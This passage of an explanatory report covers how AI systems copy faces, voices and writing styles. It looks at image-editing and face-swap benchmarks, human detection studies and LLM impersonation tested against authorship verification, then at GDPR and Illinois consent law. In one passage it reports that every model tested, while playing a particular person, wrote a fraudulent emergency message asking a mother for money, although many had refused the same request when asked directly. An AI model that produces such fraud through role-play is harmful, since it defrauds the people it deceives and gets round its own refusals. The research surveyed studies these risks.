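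The figures for general editors come from Phota Labs, which was testing its own product. Given one photograph, GPT-Image-2 scored 0.64 and Nano Banana 2 scored 0.50. With a Phota profile built from several photographs, they scored 0.78 and 0.75. The test favoured the product because the researchers compared every output with the average embedding of the photographs used to build the profile, while the unaided models had received only one picture. Some of the improvement is probably still real.

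Ren and colleagues also found conditions under which the editors did worse, and these results are perhaps more useful. GPT-Image-2's score fell from about 0.71 to 0.56 when the face took up less than a tenth of the picture's height. It fell from 0.71 to 0.53 after four successive edits of one picture, because each edit started from the errors of the last. Someone who wants a good likeness will do best with a close-up and a single request.

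A person with a public account has probably posted 24 photographs already. Removing most of them would make copies of her face somewhat worse but would not prevent copying.

### What the photograph does not show

A front view reveals little about the profile. A closed mouth hides the teeth, and a neutral face gives few clues to how the person smiles. A portrait leaves out the body, and no photograph records how someone walks. A model that has to show any of these must get them from another source.

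The face-swapping program MYSTIQUE takes the pose, expression, hair, lighting and background from a picture of somebody else, called the driving image, and puts the new face into it. To measure how much of the other person remains, Cheng and colleagues rendered 29 computer-made characters whose true face shapes they knew. On a scale where 0 means that the driving image had no effect on the result's jawline and 1 means that the jawline was copied from it, MYSTIQUE scored 0.34 and most of the older programs scored between 0.78 and 0.95, so even the best results kept some of the other person's jawline.

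Other generators fill the gaps with features that their training makes likely for that kind of face. Ren and colleagues found that the likeness weakened when an edit changed the expression and weakened further when it turned the head, because the model then had to draw features missing from the input. They add that people also recognise one another by build, proportions and posture, which ArcFace doesn't measure. *Beyond Facial Consistency* (2026) is an attempt to preserve the whole person, but most of the field still concentrates on the face.

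A model has to invent more for a video than for a still image, because the person moves. A few seconds of someone turning round and walking away requires a profile, the back of a head, a body and a gait, almost none of which a head-on portrait shows. *AnyID* (2026) describes a video generator that lets the user add further references to the main one, and reports that these help to keep the face accurate as it turns and moves. Copying inflates scores here too. *AnyID* attributes one rival system's first place for consistency to copying from the reference.

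A copy can be convincing even when all this is made up. Viewers compare it with what they know about the person, which for most of them is roughly what he looks like from the front. If that matches and the rest is plausible, they have no reason to doubt it. A classmate who has never seen the pupil on a beach has no memory to compare with a fake picture of him there. His mother knows far more, including the scar on his knee, and could catch an error that the classmate would miss.

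### Do viewers accept the copy?

In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT one photograph of each of 100 celebrities and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose, with everything else unchanged. Then 115 participants looked at 50 of the copies and at real photographs of the other 50 people, with the name shown each time, and said which were computer-generated. Their answers were right 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers estimate that participants recognised real photographs as real 70 per cent of the time, but recognised copies as computer-generated only 32 per cent of the time.

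Knowing the celebrity's face well didn't help people detect the copies. The estimated detection rate was 34 per cent for the least familiar faces and 29 per cent for the most familiar. Familiarity made people more willing to accept real photographs as real, and apparently the copies too. One explanation is that people who have seen a face in many conditions have learned to accept a lot of variation in it.

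Comparison with other pictures helped a little. When a new group saw each image between two photographs labelled as real, overall accuracy rose to 58 per cent, and participants detected about 56 per cent of the copies. Another group saw three unlabelled pictures and had to say which one, if any, was generated. When there was a copy, they identified it a third of the time, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. Someone who searches online for other pictures of a person usually doesn't know which ones are real either.

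These results don't transfer directly to the pupil. ChatGPT had probably learned celebrities' faces in training, so the one photograph was not its only source. It refused requests for some celebrities, apparently because it recognised them. WithAnyone reports the same problem with GPT-4o, which scored abnormally high on group pictures of television casts. A copy of an unknown boy may well resemble him less. On the other hand, the participants used computer screens, not phones, and knew that some of the pictures were fake. The researchers had cropped the images to the head and neck, so nobody judged an invented body.

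How accurately people recognise AI images varies a good deal with the pictures and the test. *What you see is not what you get anymore* summarises a very large earlier study in which people recognised 76 per cent of AI images of people, and another in which accuracy on faces rose from 48 to 59 per cent after participants learned about typical flaws. Those studies tested whether people could recognise an AI image, not a copy of somebody they knew.

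Ren and colleagues recruited people who knew the person in the picture. Ten volunteers, or their friends and relatives, made about 1,000 comparisons between pairs of generated images. They chose the image they preferred overall, considering likeness, quality and how well it matched the instructions, so the results don't show whether a mother would mistake a generated image of her son for a real photograph.

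Synthetic videos may be easier to detect than synthetic still images. Kramer and colleagues cite research in which people did better with videos and familiarity helped more, perhaps because the sound and lip movements were badly matched. That research is from 2024 or earlier, and a silent clip offers fewer such clues.

### Why invention does not lessen the harm

A sexual image of the pupil can harm him even if the body is invented, because the harm begins when people recognise his face and see him in a sexual scene. The image reveals no secret about him, but that does not necessarily make it less hurtful than a real one.

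A faked picture can be used for blackmail even if the person who receives it knows it is fake. The blackmailer who sent a British school altered pictures of its own pupils could hardly have expected the school to think them real. The threat was that other people would see them. A less accurate copy might fool fewer people but still be recognisable enough for blackmail.

When a fake is meant to deceive, the invented part often does the damage. The recording of the Maryland principal used a copy of his voice to deliver racist remarks he never made. A fake picture of the teacher drunk in a classroom would likewise combine her real face with an invented event. She might be able to prove that she was somewhere else that day, but the pupil has no such defence against an invented body, because nobody could decently ask him to prove that it isn't his.

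The body in a face-swapped picture may also belong to a real person, who did not agree to the new face or the new use and may never find out. Discussions of consent easily overlook this person.

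## Whether a few texts are enough to imitate a writer

To imitate the essayist, a forger can paste three or four of her posts into a chatbot and ask for another. A few seconds of speech or one photograph give a model most of what it needs to copy a voice or a face, but a few texts give it much less of what it needs to copy a writing style. The imitation will often convince a stranger, but people who know the writer are harder to fool, and software that compares authors usually rejects such imitations when the writing is informal.

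### What researchers mean by style

Researchers who study authorship treat style as a set of habits that recur in a person's writing whatever the subject. These include habits of vocabulary, sentence length, grammar, punctuation, spelling and emoji use, and writers are unaware of many of them. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) uses the linguists' term "linguistic fingerprint", although style is less stable than a fingerprint, since most people write differently to a bank than to a sister.

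A murder case shows how hard these habits can be to copy. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes how Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie in 2012 while they were travelling, then emailed her family and friends as her for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and did the same, but forensic linguists later found that she had used them for a different grammatical purpose.

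Debbie Starbuck's friends knew her, and the linguists compared texts systematically. Other forgers only have to fool a stranger, such as an editor who has never heard from the essayist. An imitation that fools the editor can still fail with friends or linguists, which is one reason published results on imitation seem to disagree.

### How software compares two texts

An authorship verification system automates part of the linguists' work. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) describes a typical one. A network trained on Reddit posts to tell writers apart turns each of two texts into an embedding, as other networks do with voices and faces. The system calculates the cosine distance between the embeddings, which is 1 minus their similarity score. If the distance is below a threshold, the system accepts the texts as the work of one person.

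To find the threshold, the researchers measured 2,144 pairs of Amazon reviews by the same person and 2,144 pairs by different people. The average distance was 0.197 for the same author and 0.371 for different authors, and a threshold of 0.265 separated the two groups best. Two reviews with a similarity of 0.8 are 0.2 apart, so they count as one person's work, while two with a similarity of 0.7 are 0.3 apart and do not. The threshold misclassifies some pairs. When a same-author pair and a different-author pair are picked at random, the same-author pair is closer about 96 per cent of the time.

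The gap in similarity scores between a successful and a failed imitation is narrow. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, which applied the same kind of network to 50 authors, reports a similarity of 0.756 for texts by one person and 0.626 for texts by different people. A score of 0.65 is therefore close to what two unrelated writers get.

Forensic linguists usually convert the score into a likelihood ratio to measure how strong the evidence is. This is the probability of getting such a score if one person wrote both texts, divided by the probability if different people wrote them. If 20 per cent of same-author pairs get a certain score and 2 per cent of different-author pairs do, the ratio is 10. Zeng and Nini report its logarithm, which is positive when the evidence favours a single author, negative when it favours two, and zero when it favours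 neither.

Subject matter can mislead these systems, because two texts about fly fishing share many words even if different people wrote them. Some methods therefore replace nouns, verbs and other topical words with labels for their word class, and compare what remains. Verification is also less reliable when texts differ in length or kind. *Keep It Private* (2024) describes a 2022 contest in which many entries did worse than a simple program that compared short sequences of characters.

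### What models do with a few examples

Wang and colleagues tested how well six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, could imitate 400 ordinary writers. Each model received five texts by a writer and a summary of a sixth, and had to write the sixth in the same style. Verification models compared the result with the real text. The table shows how often the imitation was accepted as the writer's own, with ranges across the tested models. Four of the six also did the task with only the summary.

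| Kind of writing | Accepted with no examples | Accepted with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Work emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Reddit posts | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Personal blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

For news and email, models that had seen nothing by the writer (middle column) did nearly as well as those given examples, presumably because the summary made them cover the same material as the original. The high scores in those two genres are therefore weak evidence of imitation. The blog figures are the most relevant to essayists. Five examples roughly doubled the acceptance rate, but about four in five imitations still failed.

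Increasing the number of examples from two to ten hardly improved the results. Choosing examples on the same subject as the new text made the results worse, cutting acceptance for blogs from 19 to 10 per cent. The researchers suspect that such examples show too little of the writer's range.

Zeng and Nini asked GPT-4o to rewrite emails, text messages and tweets so that they seemed to come from a different person. They tried four kinds of instruction, from a single sentence to an elaborate plan. Six authorship verification methods mostly rejected the imitations as the work of the person being imitated, although the results from one method, AdHominem, were often close to undecided. The elaborate instructions had no consistent advantage over the single sentence.

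Both teams took their emails from the same collection, written by employees of the bankrupt energy company Enron, but got nearly opposite results, probably mainly because of differences in content. Wang and colleagues gave the model a summary of each email and compared its imitation with that same email, while in the other experiment GPT-4o rewrote a stranger's email. The second design is a better test of style, though the first may be closer to what happens when a forger already knows what the victim would be writing about.

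Some of the methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by the wrong person. Zeng and Nini found a likely reason, which is that GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied than that of the writing it was supposed to match. People repeat their favourite words and constructions, and this repetition helps identify them. The methods may therefore have been detecting signs of machine writing in part, so a model that sounded more human might pass more often without imitating the author's style any better.

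### Newer models and more determined forgers

Gupta and Ishihara tested six models released around the end of 2025. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles, gave each model three reviews by one of them, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a review of a different type of product. Each model wrote 400 reviews. Of Gemini 3 Pro's reviews, 32.5 per cent passed as the reviewer's own work, compared with 2.5 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's and 1.5 per cent of Grok 4.1 Fast's. None of the reviews by GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro or DeepSeek 3.2 passed.

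Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simpler prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the examples, and 690 did when the prompt told it not to copy. Two sets of real reviews by the same people had only 58 exact matches. Image models that return the input photograph inflate their scores in the same way. For the other five models, the average distance from the examples was greater than the distance between two unrelated reviewers (0.371).

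Reviewers whose examples closely resembled one another were easier to imitate, and the relationship was clear for every model except DeepSeek's. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. An essayist who has kept the same tone for ten years, even a highly unusual one, may therefore be easier to copy than one whose tone keeps changing.

Newer models did not obviously do better. GPT 5.2, which came out well over a year after GPT-4o, never passed, though the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Neither experiment tested a model newer than January 2026, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. Gupta and Ishihara call their figures a snapshot and want researchers to repeat such tests regularly.

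The low success rates also apply to a forger who asks once and accepts the result. Alperin and colleagues (2025), whose work Gupta and Ishihara summarise, studied more strategic attacks with open-weight models and reported impersonation success rates of up to 78 per cent. Because that figure is a maximum, it shows that a determined attacker can sometimes beat verification systems, but not how often an ordinary attacker would. Still, a court should not treat a text's acceptance by such a system as proof that the essayist wrote it.

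### People who know the writer

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could fool people who knew the person being imitated. In three-minute text conversations, 114 participants talked to either someone they knew or a model imitating that person, and then said which it was. The real people passed as themselves 71 per cent of the time. Among models that took their style from a snippet of 15 to 38 messages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 25 per cent of the time, o1 12.5 per cent and GPT-4o 5 per cent. These models were too polished or too enthusiastic. They also had access to facts from the person's message history, so a forger with only the snippet would probably have done even worse.

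Imitations convince strangers more easily than people who know the writer. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages and a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate the volunteer's replies. Seven acquaintances and five strangers ranked several possible replies to a question by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. The acquaintances ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation. The strangers, who had read only a short profile, preferred some of the machine's replies to the real ones. With one volunteer and twelve judges, this is slight evidence, but the difference is what one would expect.

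Even a human impostor can be hard for a friend to detect. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), groups of three friends played a game in which one chatted as himself, another imitated him, and the third had to say which was which. The third friend was right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from guessing.

The researchers then had Gemini 1.5 Pro imitate the paper's lead author, using ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. His friends mistook the model for him in 7 of 10 rounds against a human impersonator, and in 7 of 20 rounds against the author himself. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and both concern a single person. The friends' comments are perhaps more informative. Several noticed that the model overdid his habits, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times, and one said that the real author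 uses "let's gooooo" at the end of a conversation, not at the start.

These comments and the finding that machine imitations are too varied could both be true, though they seem to conflict. A model can easily pick up a catchphrase and overuse it, but it is worse at reproducing the ordinary words a person repeats without noticing.

### When the model trains on everything

Fine-tuning can work better than prompting. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each person's messages, for less than $5 of computing. With 500 examples it passed about 25 per cent of the time, level with the best prompted model. This rose to 35 per cent with 4,000 examples and 44 per cent with the full message history. All these figures are for models with the same access to remembered facts. Training on more of a person's messages clearly helped, though the real people were still far ahead.

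In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Then 28 people with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing where they came from.

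When the models had only instructions and a few examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human imitations for faithfulness to the author's style, and the general readers had no clear preference. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one at a time. Now the trained readers chose the machine's passage as more faithful about 74 per cent of the time, and the general readers about 80 per cent. A program for detecting AI text caught 97 per cent of the earlier passages but only 3 per cent of these. The median cost was $81 per author.

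The experiment compared the model's passages with imitations written by people, so nobody had to tell its imitation of Atwood from her own writing. ChatGPT's general training had probably also included these authors' work, which would not be true of most bloggers. The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate a famous author better than a trained human usually does, at least for a page or so.

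The essayist falls between these authors and the ordinary people in the other experiments. Her hundreds of public posts are enough for fine-tuning, though perhaps not for the best results. Judging by the price the researchers quote, even the cheapest author in their experiment would have required nearly a million tokens, or very roughly 700,000 words, and few blogs are that long. But the imitations were no better for authors with more text, so a somewhat smaller collection might be enough.

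A few samples are therefore enough to imitate a writer only when the reader doesn't know the writer or isn't paying much attention. A close imitation still depends heavily on how much text is available, so writers have some protection that speakers have lost. Someone who has published three posts is harder to imitate than someone who has published three hundred, whereas the teacher's 12-second clip is enough to copy most of the sound of her voice.

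### Why a short message needs so little

Many frauds don't require close imitation. A message such as "I've changed banks, please use these details" contains hardly any style to get wrong, and it is too short for a verification system to judge with much confidence, even if the recipient had one.

Recipients also don't normally look for an impostor, just as people answering the phone don't. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that in ordinary conversation people assume others are who they claim to be. Jamie Starbuck deceived some of the people who knew his wife by doing little more than writing from her email account and using a few semicolons.

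Facts can do more than style to make a message convincing. Shi and colleagues found that every model they tested would invent an emergency and ask for money while playing a particular person, although many had refused when asked directly. In one example, the model wrote to a mother about a car accident and mentioned that she and the father had recently helped to buy the car, a detail that makes a parent unlikely to examine the writing style.

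An email from the essayist to an editor is therefore easier to forge than an article. The article has to stay convincing for a thousand words to readers who know her work, so a forger would do better to train a model on her whole blog.

### Nobody owns a style

Copyright gives her little help against either. It protects expression, meaning a writer's choice and order of words, but not ideas or style. She may have a claim if a model repeats long passages from her posts, as Gemini did with whole sentences from the reviews, but she generally has no copyright claim if it writes a new post that contains none of her sentences, however much the post sounds like her.

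She may have a better argument about the training, because fine-tuning a model on her posts involves copying them. In the United States, the dispute would probably depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors, including the effect on the market for the original work. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that their results bear directly on the market factor, because readers preferred machine-written passages that did not reproduce the author's text. This argument is stronger for a novelist who sells books than for someone who publishes essays for free. It also concerns only the copying of her posts, so it would not give her ownership of her style. Likeness statutes cover voice and appearance but not style, so her complaint about a fake essay will usually have to rest on the use of her name.

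## What consent does in data protection law

None of the four people needs to own a voice, a face or a style to have rights over information about them. In the EU, those rights come mainly from the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Consent is only one of six grounds on which the GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data, though people often describe it as a law about consent. Some company lawyers advise choosing another ground.

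### What counts as someone's data

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The teacher's clip qualifies, and probably would even without her name beside it. In Financier Worldwide's *The sweet voices of robots* (2025), two lawyers at the firm Gleiss Lutz say that a voice, like a face, may identify someone directly even if the listener doesn't know who is speaking. Processing covers almost anything done with the data, from collecting it to publishing or deleting it. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

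A copy can also be personal data, even though it shows something that never happened. *Deepfakes and the GDPR* (2025), an article by the consultancy Privacy Company, argues that false information about a recognisable person is still information about that person. Latvia's regulator takes a similar view, according to TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 3-17 July 2025* (2025). Typing "children playing" into an image generator involves no real child's data, but an image made from a photograph of a particular child may count as personal data once people can connect it with that child.

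Guidance from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, puts synthetic voices outside the GDPR, but this exception hardly covers a voice that parents recognise as the teacher's. Inside Privacy describes it as an exception for "purely synthetic" voices, and the guidance, *AI voice transcription*, concerns software that turns speech into text.

The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". According to Recital 18, an introductory note that courts use to interpret the articles, the activity must have no connection with a professional or commercial one, and companies that supply the means are not exempt. A pupil who clones the teacher's voice to amuse his brother therefore probably needs no permission under the GDPR, but the service he uses still has to comply. Privacy Company thinks the exemption is unlikely to cover posts on a public account, even a personal one that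 makes no money.

### Consent and its five alternatives

Article 6 of the GDPR lists the six legal bases. A controller needs at least one of them for each use of the data.

| Legal basis | Could someone use it to clone the teacher's voice? |
|---|---|
| Her consent | Yes, if she gives it for that purpose |
| A contract with her | Only if she is a party to it, as a voice actor might be |
| A legal obligation | No law obliges anyone to clone her |
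| Someone's vital interests | Not in any realistic case |
| A public task | Hardly, though it may let a public school publish the original clip |
| Legitimate interests | Sometimes, if her own interests do not outweigh the cloner's |

Valid consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". A person gives it freely only if she can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. Under recital 43, consent is doubtful where the controller has much more power than she does, particularly if it is a public authority. Consent is specific if it covers stated purposes and lets her agree to separate uses separately where that makes sense. It is informed only if she knows at least who the controller is and what it intends to do with her data. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. The controller must be able to prove that she consented, and must make withdrawing as easy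 as agreeing.

Under these conditions, consent to the collection of data does not count as consent to a copy made from it. When the teacher agreed to the school's clip, nobody told her that it would be used for a speech model or that a cloning company would be the controller, so she has not consented to either. For the same reason, the voice actors' old contracts would probably not count as consent to cloning, even though they granted unlimited rights to the recordings.

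Legitimate interests are the most important alternative to consent. The controller must have a real interest, need the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the person concerned, especially if that person is a child. Under Recital 47, much depends on what people could reasonably expect when someone collected their data. A comedian imitating a minister has a decent argument, but a company that wants the teacher's voice for its app has a poor one, because she could hardly have expected her welcome message to be used that way.

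DLA Piper's *Deepfakes and the law* (2026) concludes that explicit consent is the only tenable basis in most deepfake cases, though it leaves room for legitimate interests, journalism and satire. This is a law firm's general assessment, and a court would still have to weigh each case.

A company can often rely on its contract with the voice actor instead of consent. The Gleiss Lutz lawyers recommend this for commercial cloning, comparing it to the way film producers use actors' data. They consider consent "less than ideal" because the speaker can revoke it and the rules restrict bundling it with other terms. They still advise companies to define the permitted uses precisely and set a time limit on them, partly because a very broad and irrevocable agreement may be invalid under personality rights law.

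Under the GDPR, people's rights depend on the legal basis for using their data. Someone who consented can withdraw that consent. If a company relies on legitimate interests instead, the person can object, and the company must stop unless it shows compelling reasons that override the person's own. Neither right applies to processing necessary for a contract. The actor who signed may therefore have less power under the GDPR to stop a clone than the teacher, who never agreed to anything.

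Both can ask for erasure in some circumstances, such as when the controller no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. The controller normally has a month to respond, or three in complicated cases, and can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression or a legal claim. If someone withdraws consent, the controller must delete the data unless it has another legal basis, but the withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.

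Erasure should extend to a model fine-tuned on someone's voice. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, reasoned that developers cannot treat a model as anonymous if they designed it to mimic the person whose recordings trained it. A zero-shot model leaves less to erase. The service can delete the teacher's clip and her identity embedding, but the model can clone her just as well if someone uploads the clip again.

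### Is cloning a use of biometric data?

Article 9 prohibits processing certain kinds of sensitive data unless one of ten exceptions applies. These kinds include data about health, political opinions and sex life, as well as "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". The exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interests, so if Article 9 covers cloning, a cloning service loses its main alternative to asking for consent.

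The lawyers in Financier Worldwide think Article 9 typically does not cover commercial voice cloning, because its purpose is to produce speech rather than to identify anyone. The wording supports them. Article 4 already defines biometric data as the result of technical processing that can "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person, so Article 9's additional words about purpose would be redundant if it applied to all such data. Privacy Company reaches a similar conclusion about deepfakes. It relies on recital 51, which counts photographs as biometric data only when they are processed with technical means that allow unique identification, and sees no reason to treat fake photographs differently unless someone runs them through face recognition.

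The opposing argument is that an identity embedding meets the definition because it comes from technical processing and can identify someone whatever its holder intends. Google, for instance, trained its 2018 encoder to tell speakers apart. Recital 51 also refers to means "allowing" identification, not to anyone's intention. Someone who stole the teacher's embedding could use it to search for her in other recordings, so the risk exists as soon as a service stores the embedding.

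The law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) comes close to this view when it suggests that a voice could be biometric data because it can uniquely identify a person. It also quotes California's privacy statute, which covers voice recordings "from which an identifier template" can be extracted. That test depends on what someone could do with a recording. Article 9 of the GDPR has no similar wording, which arguably supports the opposing view. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) treats voiceprints as requiring explicit consent under the GDPR, but it concerns systems that check a customer's identity, where the purpose is not in dispute.

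Regulators have not settled how the law applies to a service that computes an embedding, generates a sentence with it and deletes it. Liechtenstein's data protection commissioner, in an interview summarised by TechGDPR, says that using voices for training and cloning requires explicit, informed consent, and that general or tacit agreement is not enough. Article 9 also sets an "explicit" standard for consent, but the summary does not tie the commissioner's requirement to that article. The European Data Protection Board's 2021 guidelines on voice assistants call voice data inherently biometric, but apply Article 9 when someone processes it to uniquely identify a person. The Dutch regulator's 2024 decision against Clearview AI concerned a company whose whole purpose was to identify people, using a search engine for faces built from pictures on the internet.

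The regulation's wording seems to support the argument from purpose better than the argument from the embedding. The argument from the embedding would also make protection depend on software design, although recital 15 calls for protection that does not depend on the technique. Systems that continue a recording in the same voice do not need a separate identity embedding, so a service might escape Article 9 by choosing such a system.

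But under the argument from purpose, a service that checks consent carefully may take on a duty under Article 9 that a careless one avoids. The best way to check that the speaker really agreed is to have her read a sentence aloud and compare her voice with the sample, and that comparison does aim to confirm who she is. PatientDesk AI, the developer of the Turkish speech model, runs such a check for its fine-tuned clones and, as Saygili and colleagues report, asks for separate consent to the biometric comparison. Its instant clones need only a statement from the user.

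A copy can also fall under Article 9 because of what it depicts. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), an online advertisement used a woman's photographs and falsely offered sexual services in her name. The court treated the advertisement as data about her sex life, and Woods (2025) notes in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that it did so regardless of whether the claim was true. By the same reasoning, a sexual image of the pupil should count as sensitive data whether or not his face is biometric data.

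Speech can contain sensitive data in the same way. PwC Legal's *Voices as personal data* describes a project to measure street noise in Antwerp. Belgium's regulator found that the recordings might contain sensitive data because passers-by talk about politics and health. A cloned message in which the teacher asks for money for a sick relative might qualify because it mentions illness, but one about an unpaid school trip would not.

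The rules may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) that the member states wanted to keep the existing definition of personal data but to allow the use of sensitive data, with safeguards, for biometric verification and for training AI models. Allowing it for verification could make it easier for services to check speakers' identities, while allowing it for training could weaken the need for consent. The privacy campaign group noyb objects in its statement *AI* that the text creates "massive loopholes for AI". The text is still a negotiating position, and the European Parliament had not agreed its own when White wrote.

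### Data someone has "manifestly made public"

Article 9 has an exception for sensitive data that the person has "manifestly made public". A cloning company might argue that this covers any voice on the internet, but the argument is weak in the teacher's case because the school published the clip. She agreed to be in it, but the exception requires that she herself clearly chose to make the data public.

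The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the exception narrowly in a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. For the exception to apply, a person must have explicitly chosen, in full knowledge of the facts, to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. A person who posts to what she believes is a small group of friends has not made that choice. The teacher could also argue that she made a recording public, not the embedding that a company later computed from it, although no ruling on cloning confirms this.

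The essayist and the voice actor are easier targets because they published their own work. But the exception only lifts the prohibition in Article 9. The company still needs one of the six legal bases, and public availability is not one of them. It also has to respect purpose limitation, the rule against reusing data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which it was collected. A Spanish draft law that DLA Piper describes would state explicitly that sharing one's image on social media does not authorise others to reuse it elsewhere, but that draft is part of the law on likeness, not data protection.

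### The Illinois written release

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is probably closer to what people imagine a consent law to be. Before collecting someone's biometric identifier, a private company or individual must explain in writing what they are collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. The act has no general alternative to consent like the GDPR's legitimate interests. It also applies to private individuals, whom the GDPR often exempts. State and local government agencies are outside its scope, so it probably does not cover public schools.

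The act's list of identifiers includes voiceprints and scans of face geometry but excludes photographs and writing samples, so it does not protect the essayist. It is also unclear whether an ordinary recording counts as a voiceprint. In a 2021 article in Biometric Update, the lawyer Ted Claypoole suggested that one could read the act as prohibiting the capture, analysis and storage of voices, but the reporter thought this argument weaker than his argument about the GDPR. A safer reading is that downloading the teacher's clip needs no release, but computing an identity embedding from it may.

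The act covers voiceprints whether or not anyone uses them for identification, so a company can't avoid it just by saying that it wanted to generate speech. But in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that data must at least be capable of identifying someone to count as an identifier, and rejected a claim over numerical face signatures that Meta could not connect to anybody. A cloning service that receives an unnamed clip could try a similar defence, arguing that it doesn't know whose voice it is.

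Individuals can sue under the act without waiting for a regulator or proving a financial loss. The court can award $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual damages if they are higher. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. Under that ruling, an app that negligently took one person's voiceprint 300 times could, in theory, have owed her $300,000. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same identifier by the same method, which reduces that claim to $1,000. The amendment also allows electronic signatures on the release.

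In 2023 Illinois residents sued Prisma Labs under the act, alleging that its Lensa app, which turned users' selfies into AI portraits, took their face geometry without a proper release. A federal court in California sent the dispute to arbitration, so it did not decide whether the act covered the app.

### The teacher's clip, actor by actor

Suppose the teacher works in an EU country, someone downloads the 12-second clip, and a fake message in her voice reaches the parents.

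The school needs a legal basis for recording her and publishing the clip, but not necessarily consent. A public school might rely on its public task, and a private one on legitimate interests, if it can show that the clip is necessary. If the school chooses consent, it must ask her and be able to show that she could have refused her employer without being penalised. She can complain to the national regulator or go to court if the school ignores these rules. When she leaves and withdraws her consent, the school must delete the clip unless it has another legal basis for keeping it. It must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers using the clip that she wants it erased, but it has no practical way to know who downloaded it.

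A parent who downloads the clip to show a grandmother falls within the household exemption and doesn't need anyone's consent. The exemption doesn't cover a company that collects recordings to train a speech model. The company needs its own legal basis and would most likely claim legitimate interests, which don't require the speaker's consent. It must tell her within a month that it holds her data and where the data came from. But Article 14 excuses a controller if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and a company with millions of clips will probably claim disproportionate effort. If she never learns that the company has her data, she can't in practice object to its use.

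**The cloning service** cannot rely on its user's household exemption. If it decides why and how to process the clip, it is a controller and needs either the teacher's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs her interests. If it only follows a business customer's instructions, it may be a processor, and the customer then needs the legal basis. A service that relies on consent must be able to prove it. Many services ask the user to tick a box confirming that the speaker agreed, as PatientDesk AI does for its instant clones. The box records the user's claim, not the teacher's own statement, and if the user lied, the service does not have her consent.

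She can ask the service whether it holds her data, demand erasure and complain to a regulator, which can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its group's annual turnover. She may have trouble getting an answer from the service, because Article 11 releases a controller from most of these requests if it can show that it cannot identify the person, unless she supplies more information. She may therefore have to send the service another recording to find out whether it has copied her voice.

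The service's location also matters. EU law covers a company with no office in the EU if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there. A foreign service that sells to European customers probably meets that test. One that accepts only customers elsewhere may not, even if the voice it copies belongs to a teacher in Lyon. Where regulators have jurisdiction, they can act quickly. DLA Piper reports that in October 2025 Italy's regulator issued an urgent order restricting the processing of Italian users' data by a platform used to make fake nude images.

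If a private user clones someone for a joke that stays within his family, the GDPR does not require that person's consent or give them a claim against him. If he makes the joke public, he probably becomes a controller and needs a legal basis. The GDPR should also apply to a fraudster who uses a clone to defraud parents, because fraud is not a household activity in any ordinary sense, but this adds little to the criminal law he is already breaking. He will not ask for consent, and the person he cloned or the police must identify him before they can enforce any right against him.

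In the case of the false advertisement, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the operator of the online marketplace was a controller. Before publishing, such an operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person they describe or has that person's explicit consent. Without such consent or another exception, it must refuse to publish. The marketplace had removed the advertisement within an hour of the woman's complaint, but copies had already appeared on other sites. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, an appeal court reversed the award, and a further appeal led to the ruling.

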